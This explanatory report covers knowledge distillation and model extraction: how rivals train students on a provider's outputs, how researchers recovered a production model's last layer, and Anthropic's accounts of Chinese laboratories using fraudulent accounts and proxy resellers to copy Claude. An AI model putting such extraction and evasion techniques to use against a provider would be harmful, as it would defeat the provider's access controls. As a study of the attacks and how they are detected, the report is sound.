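# Can the behaviour of a deployed AI model be protected from competitors as a strategic asset?

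## What is a model's behaviour, and how can a competitor learn from it?

An AI model's behaviour is what it does in response to inputs: the answers it gives, the code it writes, its use of software tools and any reasoning it shows. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell this behaviour. A customer types a question into a chat window, or the customer's software sends a request through an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs use the model), and the model returns an answer. The customer can keep these answers and, with enough of them, train another model to respond in much the same way, which engineers call distillation.

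Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models, and is now a source of dispute between companies and between states. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to distil its model Claude in bulk. People disagree about whether such copying is theft or ordinary competition, and much of the disagreement depends on what a competitor obtains.

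### What a provider can keep and what it must hand over

A provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, controls four things a rival might want: the chips that do the computing, the training data (the text and other material the model learned from), the weights (the numbers that training produced, which anyone who holds them can use to run the model), and the model's behaviour.

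A company can keep its chips, data and weights in-house because customers don't need them to use the model. A customer sends a request to the provider's computers, the model runs there, and the provider returns only the outputs. Users see the model's behaviour through these outputs, which can be text, code or actions. Some developers choose to publish their weights, and their models are called "open-weight".

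A provider has much less choice about revealing its model's behaviour, because it would have nothing to sell if nobody could see the model's answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described the same tension in the much simpler prediction services of the time, whose owners charged the public for queries but wanted to keep the model confidential. A provider can choose its customers, limit their use and withhold parts of the model's output, but it still has to reveal some behaviour.

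*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave distillation its name, helps explain why a model's answers can be enough to teach another model. It notes that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, and proposes a more abstract view in which the knowledge is a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, a second model with different weights, size and design can hold the same knowledge, and it can learn that knowledge from examples of the mapping, which include every answer a customer receives.

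### Learning from the full probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token according to those probabilities.

In distillation one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the version that Hinton and his co-authors described, the student's developer has the teacher's full list of probabilities, and softens them first:

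$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the teacher's logit for option i, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher T flattens them, which raises the probabilities of unlikely options enough to affect the training. The developer feeds the same input to both models, computes the student's probabilities at the same T, and measures the mismatch by cross-entropy, which is the negative sum of each teacher probability times the logarithm of the student's probability for that option. The developer then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this over many inputs. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

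The unlikely options matter because their probabilities show how the teacher generalises, which a label alone does not. In the paper's example, an image-recognition model gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot.

Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned about threes from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits. The network was small and the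 task was easy, but the result shows that a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up abilities that nobody demonstrated to it directly.

### Learning from text alone

An outside competitor rarely gets those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits. APIs once returned token probabilities quite widely, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, and many providers have since restricted them. What remains is the text, and for text the student's loss is

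$$-\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives to that token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. A term is large when the teacher's next token was one the student thought improbable. Training lowers the sum, which makes the recorded answer more probable. Language models learn from any other text by the same loss, so a competitor needs no special machinery. It needs the answers.

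A toy example shows the value of the missing probabilities. Suppose the teacher has a vocabulary of only three words and assigns them logits of 4, 2 and 0 as the next word after "Stir the soup so that it does not".

| Next word | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | One sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 0.867 | 0.665 | 1 |
| stick | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 |
| freeze | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0 |

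An untrained student gives each of the three words a probability of one third. At T = 1, the correction to each of its logits is proportional to the target probability minus the student's own. If the competitor sees only the word "burn", the correction raises "burn" by 0.67 and lowers the other two by 0.33 each, as though "stick" and "freeze" were equally bad. With the full probabilities, the correction raises "burn" by 0.53, lowers "stick" by 0.22 and lowers "freeze" by 0.32. The student therefore learns from a single example that "stick" is a plausible word here and "freeze" is not.

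The competitor could repeat the request, and over many samples the average correction would match the one from the full probabilities. But there is about a 24% chance that ten repetitions would all return "burn". It would take 63 requests on average to see "freeze" once, and roughly 6,200 to estimate its probability to within a tenth of its value. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of requests needed to learn the teacher's preferences, but a competitor can still learn them.

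In practice the handicap can be smaller than the arithmetic suggests. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared two ways of training a student translation model. One student learned to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. The other trained only on the teacher's translations of the whole training set, as if they were ordinary data. For English to German, the text-only student did better. A much smaller student trained this way came close to the teacher's quality and ran ten times faster. A finished translation apparently contains a good deal of information that word-by-word matching misses, since an early wrong word spoils the words after it.

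The meaning of "distillation" has changed with the practice. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly documented language models, points out that the strict 2015 technique is impossible through APIs that hide the probabilities. He writes that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote. Sokhansanj notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that the word now also covers using a strong model to judge a weaker one.

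### Three uses of a teacher

The most familiar method is to have the teacher write example answers. The competitor assembles prompts in the area where its student is weak, sends them through the API, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains on the rest. Only the requests reach the provider's systems. The competitor does the filtering and training on its own machines, which the provider doesn't control. Libon and colleagues therefore measure a distiller's resources by how many calls it can make and how many distinct prompts it has. A distiller with more calls than prompts can ask again when the first answer was wrong.

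In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Lambert puts the size of distillation datasets at around a million prompts with high-quality answers, and says that getting the prompts is often the hardest part. Distillers need complete answers from the API, and also the tool calls if the model operates software. They also want the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Many providers now show only a summary of the trace.

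Training a student model on a teacher's answers has a weakness that grows with the length of the answers. The student trains on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own. After a mistake, it has to continue from text that the teacher's answer never contained. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result from robot learning: when a student imitates an expert with a small error rate, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps.

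That is one reason to use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the teacher is the grader, the student gets feedback on its own work, including its mistakes. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind. The teacher answers a question four times, compares its answers with eight attempts by the student, and writes weighted criteria. It then checks each attempt against each criterion.

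One of their problems is whether any whole number n makes n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 divisible by 2024. None does, because the first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the total is odd and can't be divisible by 2024. One student attempt found the factorisation and argued coherently, but missed the general point about odd and even. It earned 17 of 22 points. Another attempt made up a derivation and guessed 337. It earned 5 points, all for stating a final answer. A judge that gave one overall mark had separated the two attempts only slightly, scoring them 0.70 and 0.55.

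On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the student, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B, began with an average score of 15.6%, against the teacher's 56.5%. Training on the teacher's written answers raised its score to 17.3%. A standard method that used the teacher's full probabilities raised it to 32.8%, and the grading method, which used only text, raised it to 45.9%. The grading method therefore closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, compared with 42% for the method that used probabilities. Hong and colleagues attribute this difference to the grading criteria tracking whether an attempt was correct, while the teacher's probabilities tended to favour fluent reasoning even when it was wrong. The test covered only one pair of models and one kind of problem, and written answers may work better in other set-ups. Still, it shows that a competitor without the probabilities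 does not always do worse, despite what the soup example might suggest.

For a competitor to use a model as a grader, the API only has to accept the student's attempt and return a short verdict, without probabilities or reasoning traces. The competitor needs steady access throughout training, because the student keeps changing and earlier verdicts become outdated. Grading also takes a great many calls or very long ones, since a single question with eight attempts and up to twelve criteria can require 96 verdicts. Lambert doubts that anyone can afford this with the most expensive models, and calls graders in reinforcement learning "messy". His doubt concerns training at the scale of the leading laboratories, which an experiment on a 4-billion-parameter student does not really address.

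A teacher can also produce training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs many problems, each preferably with a way to check the result, such as tests that a program must pass. Anthropic lists generating tens of thousands of unique tasks among the purposes it has seen, alongside collecting answers. The API only has to return the text or code of the task. The student then learns from its own attempts, so its training need not include any of the teacher's answers.

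### How this differs from taking the model

Someone who steals a model's weights has copied a file and can run the identical model on any input, without the provider's filters or records. A distiller needs its own model, along with the chips and engineers to train it, and ends up with an approximation that works best on the kinds of input it asked about. Sokhansanj notes, in a legal context, that the distiller does not break into any system or download weights or source code, and that the provider's model remains a black box to it.

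In some research that falls between the two, an attacker works out a model's actual numbers from its answers. This proved easy for simple models. Tramèr and colleagues attacked several kinds, including logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a confidence score. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknown numbers, and each query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are generally enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, they recovered an exact equivalent of a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds, using 650 queries. A decision tree on another service, BigML, took 4,013 queries. The attacks still worked when a service returned only labels, but they needed up to a hundred times as many queries because a label reveals less about the model than a confidence score does.

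Nobody has solved for all of a language model's billions of weights in this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model's last layer turns an internal list of a few thousand numbers into a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, so the logits can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. They reconstructed full lists of logits from the partial probabilities that OpenAI's API then returned, and counted the independent directions to find the model's width, which is the length of that internal list. The same calculation gave them the layer's weights, up to a change of coordinates. This cost under $20 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they obtained the width and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

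OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Later work, such as *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), has looked one layer deeper, but that is still far from recovering a model that could answer a question. Carlini and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which means reproducing the target on every input, from accuracy, which means performing as well as the target in some domain, and they pursued fidelity. A distiller needs only accuracy, which it can get by training on the model's ordinary answers. A provider can't prevent this by disabling the API option that leaks the last layer, because the model still has to answer its users.

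Leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic says in the same announcement that accuses its rivals. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, the mid-sized model in Anthropic's range, was ahead of the larger Opus, and credits much of that to good internal distillation from Opus. Unauthorised distillation uses the same training, but the teacher's provider forbids it. Providers often call it a "distillation attack". Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) defines that term more narrowly, as covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy one model's capabilities into another without the original developer's permission. If a start-up openly trained a rival model on a few thousand answers obtained through an account in its own name, it might well breach its contract with the provider, but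 the training would not fit that definition.

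## Why do some companies and governments call model behaviour a strategic asset?

A strategic asset is something that gives the company or country holding it an advantage over rivals, as an oil reserve or a chip industry can. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told the leaders of the US Congress in a letter that "Frontier AI systems are now strategic assets", frontier meaning the most advanced. He was asking for government computing capacity, which he compared to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, and he did not mention copying. Applying the phrase to a model's behaviour takes a longer argument, with five premises:

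- Behaviour costs a great deal to create.
- It gives its holder a commercial or national lead.
- Others can acquire it cheaply from outputs.
- The holder can exclude them.
- The lead lasts long enough to matter.

### Who asserts what

Few dispute that AI models are expensive to develop. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cite data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. A competitor that trains on the finished model's answers can skip some of the failed experiments, but it still has to run some of its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese laboratories, also spend more on experiments than on their final training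 runs.

Investors worry about whether an AI company can defend its commercial lead. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked two analysts how Anthropic's accusation of copying against Alibaba might affect its planned stock market listing. Jay Ritter, who studies such listings, said it could make Anthropic look important in the rivalry with China, or it could make investors doubt future profits if Anthropic can't defend its lead. He expected the second effect to be stronger. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook was less worried. He compared choosing between US and Chinese models to choosing between new and used cars, and said that US companies don't yet trust the cheaper Chinese models.

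Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quoted a software executive who said that open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Another said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. A copy can therefore take customers without being as good as the original. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), an April memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the copies lack the full capabilities of American models but sell for less.

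Governments care more about the national lead. The White House holds that the US must prevail in AI to set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. It argues that being first matters because a government can field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Wildeford and Bearman add that models now help to build their successors. A country that narrows the gap by copying is therefore better placed to develop the next models.

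Anthropic and OpenAI both say that copying a model's capabilities is cheap. Anthropic wrote in February that competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. In a memo reported by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work.

The cost of the tokens used for distillation can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's price as $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At the Opus price of $20 per million, 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000 and 100 billion would cost $2 million. These may not be the sums anyone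 paid, since the prices date from October 2026. The estimates also exclude the cost of prompts, engineers and training the student model. But even if the full cost were a hundred times the larger figure, it would be about 1% of $18 billion. How much ability a developer gains this way is disputed.

The claim that the holder can exclude others has the weakest support, and the companies mostly treat exclusion as a goal. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it reported that Chinese laboratories had copied Claude's behaviour on a large scale, and it said no company could solve the problem alone.

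### Does copying get round chip controls, or depend on chips?

The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic says that distillation undermines these controls because it gives Chinese laboratories another way to catch up. It also says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. These claims seem at first to conflict, because if distillation is a way around a chip shortage, the shortage should not prevent it.

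They are consistent if distillation multiplies the value of chips without replacing them. Epoch AI considers laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, and guesses that distillation could reduce the computing power they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the saving is fourfold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips performs as if it had 40%, so the controls have lost much of their effect. If tighter controls halve its chips, that falls to 20%. Each chip it loses reduces its progress four times as much as it would without distillation.

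Chip controls would hardly hinder a laboratory that wanted only to copy a model's behaviour, starting from a base model that somebody else had published. The provider's own chips generate the teacher model's answers, and training a student model on them can take little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights) per token. A student with 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 billion tokens, would need about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴, about 5,000 times as many.

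A laboratory that wants to approach the frontier also has to train a large base model, run reinforcement learning and serve its customers, and computing capacity for this work is scarce. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. So Anthropic is right that a serious rival needs chips, but the rival needs them mostly for this other work rather than for copying.

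The argument is also difficult to test. If Chinese laboratories fall behind, Anthropic can say the controls are working, and if they keep up, it can blame distillation and smuggled chips and call for tighter controls. Testing the argument would require an independent measure of how much distillation contributes to their progress. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, whose models are among China's strongest, accounted for only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported. Wildeford and Bearman, who want sanctions on the copiers, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

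### Behaviour compared with chips, data and weights

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep others from using them. By both measures, chips are the easiest of the four assets to guard. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. Substitutes are slow to make. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% of the computing power that Nvidia does in 2026. Some chips still reach China. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

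| Asset | Can many use it at once? | Can the owner exclude others? | How fast does it lose value? | What does copying cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, a chip busy with one job can't do another | Largely, apart from smuggling and rental abroad | Over several years, as newer chips replace them | Billions of dollars and years of engineering |
| Training data | Yes | Yes for private data, no for public web pages | Slowly for general text, faster for news and code | Almost nothing with the file in hand, a great deal to assemble afresh |
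| Weights | Yes, if each user has chips to run them | Yes, while the file stays secret | Within months, as better models appear | Almost nothing with the file in hand, but getting it means breaking in |
| Behaviour | Yes, if the provider has enough chips | Only in part, because customers must see outputs | Within months, as better models appear | Perhaps $80,000 to $2 million for outputs, plus training, for an imperfect copy |

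A chip's value also depends on how many other chips there are. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the computing capacity added each year is about 2.5 times what was added the year before, so one year's new chips provide only about 40% as much capacity as the next year's.

The controls on chips are also hard to apply to model behaviour because they were designed for physical goods. A customs officer who stops a shipment leaves the buyer with fewer chips, but a provider that closes a competitor's account can't take back the answers the competitor has already recorded.

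### The trouble with selling information

A provider has to show a model's behaviour to sell it, which is an example of a general problem with selling information. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer can't know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. Even after a sale, any buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Arrow thought legal rights could help only partly, because using information productively reveals some of it.

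A model provider escapes part of this paradox because it sells single answers, while the valuable thing is the ability to produce them. A lawyer who tries the model on one contract finds out whether it drafts well, but still has to pay to have the next one drafted. A customer who keeps a million answers, however, has enough examples to train another model. That customer is then in the position of Arrow's purchaser, except that making the copy takes time and money, and the provider can keep charging for answers in the meantime.

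Arrow's analysis partly supports each side of the dispute over copying. Once information exists, he argued, society makes the best use of it by distributing it free apart from the cost of sending it. On that view, a cheap copy of a good model benefits nearly everyone but the seller. But free distribution gives nobody a reason to invest in producing the information, and Arrow expected competitive markets to spend too little on invention. Providers likewise fear that copying will reduce the returns that pay for the next model. Copying hasn't visibly deterred investors so far, given how fast new computing capacity is growing.

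### How long does a lead last?

The gap between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a developer's lead lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, the gap was 64 days, counted from the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days. Willison's post shows that Moonshot had been selling Kimi through its API for 12 days before it published the weights, so paying customers could get a model with the same score 52 days after Fable 5.1's release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

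Other estimates vary with the method. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026 on its capabilities index. The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry compared the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the version before GLM-5.3 and estimated that it was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier models.

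These figures probably understate the lead that customers notice. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks (standard tests), found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which can make the gap look smaller. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

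The gaps also don't measure distillation alone. Followers do their own research and learn from published work and from knowing that something is possible, so a provider that guarded its outputs perfectly would still lose its lead eventually. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

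Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on how the holder uses it. In cybersecurity, a few months can matter a lot, because defenders can use them to repair their software with a tool that most attackers lack. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and says that Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

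Axios was more pessimistic about such leads. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. But general benchmarks don't specifically measure cyber capabilities, and Barry's October figure for GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, still falls within Amodei's range.

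A three-month lead is short for a business, but a company can renew it by releasing another model. By 3 December Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337. Arrow mentions newspapers as a successful trade in information, and their contents go stale in a day. A model provider's business is similar, with a longer cycle and far higher costs. Competitors can copy the new model too. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

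By Anthropic's own, stricter standard, the present American lead is too short. In the 2028 scenario it wants to avoid, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" American ones, which is roughly the gap estimated today. The strategic asset is therefore partly something Anthropic hopes better policy will create.

### Did the providers copy first?

Many people find it odd that AI companies complain when others learn from their work. Sokhansanj observes that the companies built their models on open-source software, published research and "the commons of human knowledge", and improve them with data from their users. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that OpenAI asked the US to apply fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed use of copyrighted work, to AI. OpenAI presented this as a way to keep the American lead. The companies also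 learn from one another. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

Wildeford and Bearman say the difference lies in intent, because the copier aims to replicate a rival's capabilities without paying for the research. They compare it to a restaurant owner who orders a famous dish hundreds of times to work out the recipe. Most people would call that ordinary competition, so the comparison may help the other side more. It stops being ordinary competition if the restaurant has barred the owner and he keeps coming back under false names. Anthropic similarly alleges fraudulent accounts as well as copying. Sokhansanj proposes that policy address the fraud without giving providers a new right over their outputs.

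The objection doesn't affect most of the strategic argument, because a model's behaviour can be expensive to develop, valuable and easy to copy whatever its makers learned from. But it does weaken the case for public help. A company can limit its own service without explaining where its training data came from, but if it has asked the state to let it learn from other people's work, it is harder for it to ask the state to stop others learning from its own. Sokhansanj also worries that such protection would concentrate AI in the few companies that already have the most computing power and user data.

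### Keeping the model in-house

A provider can stop competitors from collecting outputs by not selling the model at all. Arrow argued that the owner of unprotected information can keep an effective monopoly over it only by being its sole user. The drawbacks he saw were that society loses the benefit of wider use and that the owner may be worse than others at exploiting the information.

The second drawback is shrinking for AI companies, because one of the best uses of a strong model is building the next one. Epoch AI expects the gains from using models this way to grow in the next few years, and lists withholding the best models as one reason distillation may not let followers keep up. Public estimates of the gap also leave out withheld models, so outsiders could underestimate the lead.

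A company that withholds a model gives up revenue it could have spent on chips, and Anthropic counts revenue and investment among America's main advantages over China. Withholding also works against Anthropic's aim of having the rest of the world adopt American AI, because it prevents foreign governments and businesses from building on the model.

Providers can limit how much of a model's behaviour competitors are able to copy. Releasing Mythos Preview to selected partners kept its users few and known, though any of them could in principle have recorded its answers. A provider could also keep its largest model for internal use and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. Competitors could then copy what the smaller model does, but they would have no outputs from the larger one to train on.

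## What copying has been reported, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of the public evidence of unauthorised distillation comes from companies that say rivals copied them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some also comes from the US government, Chinese research papers and a few anonymous insiders.

### The first accusations

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). People outside these companies had little evidence by which to judge the claim. In NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), analysts at the University of Virginia considered whether DeepSeek had stolen a model's weights, which would be more serious. They saw no way to find out, but thought it unlikely because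 there were no secondary signs of a theft.

In a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated third-party routers" to hide where their requests came from. It also wrote that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, published by The News, quotes these passages. If OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, this is good evidence that DeepSeek staff gathered its outputs and tried to hide it. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek used those outputs to train R1, because it concerns how staff got access, not which outputs went into which model. But in April, Mahmood, a policy analyst, told the same committee as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1.

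Google also reported an attack that February, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. On 23 February, Anthropic reported over 150,000 exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models, of copying the behaviour of Anthropic's models. It made the accusation in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, before a hearing on AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reports a total of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June.

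### Anthropic's September report

The longest account so far is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. In it, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of copying and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. The last column below shows the average number of exchanges per day.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
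| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, though Anthropic gives no total and the periods differ too much for the sum to mean much. DeepSeek ranks third by total but second by daily rate. Its share looked negligible in February, but in two weeks of July it made 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

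The 151 million exchanges for Alibaba overlap in time with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so the two can't be added. The increase could mean that Alibaba sent far more requests over the summer, or that Anthropic later linked more accounts to it.

The counts are also a poor guide to how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up text that Zhipu had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It kept at least some of the answers for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some customers who were using its models through coding tools. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but apparently didn't show the users the results.

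Anthropic also describes copying that would not appear in such counts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy reseller, a service that resells access to a model through accounts it controls. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that MiniMax wanted the users' conversations.

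### How Anthropic identified the companies

A single account used for copying often looks harmless. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day, which is no more than an ordinary customer might send. Anthropic therefore had to link the accounts, work out who controlled them and establish what that company did with the answers.

Connections between accounts are the easiest thing to show. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic pointed to shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Hundreds of accounts in different names are unlikely to share payment methods and send similar prompts at coordinated times by coincidence.

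A provider can try to identify who runs the accounts from each request's network address and metadata, such as when the request was sent and by what software. Proxy resellers hide the original address, but their customers' mistakes can still reveal who they are. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says that in some cases other companies saw the same people behaving the same way on their own systems. That would be valuable corroboration, but Anthropic doesn't name those companies or say which cases they confirmed.

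Resellers make the number of requests attributed to each company less certain than the identity of the companies. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So even if an Alibaba engineer used an account, some of its requests may have come from other customers. The figure of 151 million depends on how Anthropic separated the customers' requests, which it hasn't explained.

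It is harder still to show that a company used the answers for training, because employees of an AI laboratory may just want help with their programming. The best evidence is the content of their requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between markers before answering. Someone who only wanted working code would have little reason to do that thousands of times. The timing of requests also helps. Anthropic compared MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product roadmap, and detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

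Some companies may also have given Anthropic evidence against themselves by using Claude for development work. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to help build its internal model-development systems. If that code passed through Claude, Anthropic could have read it in its own records. Anthropic doesn't say so, but this would explain how it can describe steps that took place on other companies' machines.

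### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this because the account records are private. Anthropic's September report lists internet domains and a network address that any security researcher can look up in a case about fake dating apps, but it gives no such list for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold one, since it could show the copiers how they were detected, but readers have to take the company's word for who was behind the accounts.

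A lawsuit could force Anthropic to show its records to the other side, but the company had not announced one as of the day after its February announcement (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). An outsider could also look for traces of Claude in the accused companies' models, but that is a separate kind of evidence with its own problems.

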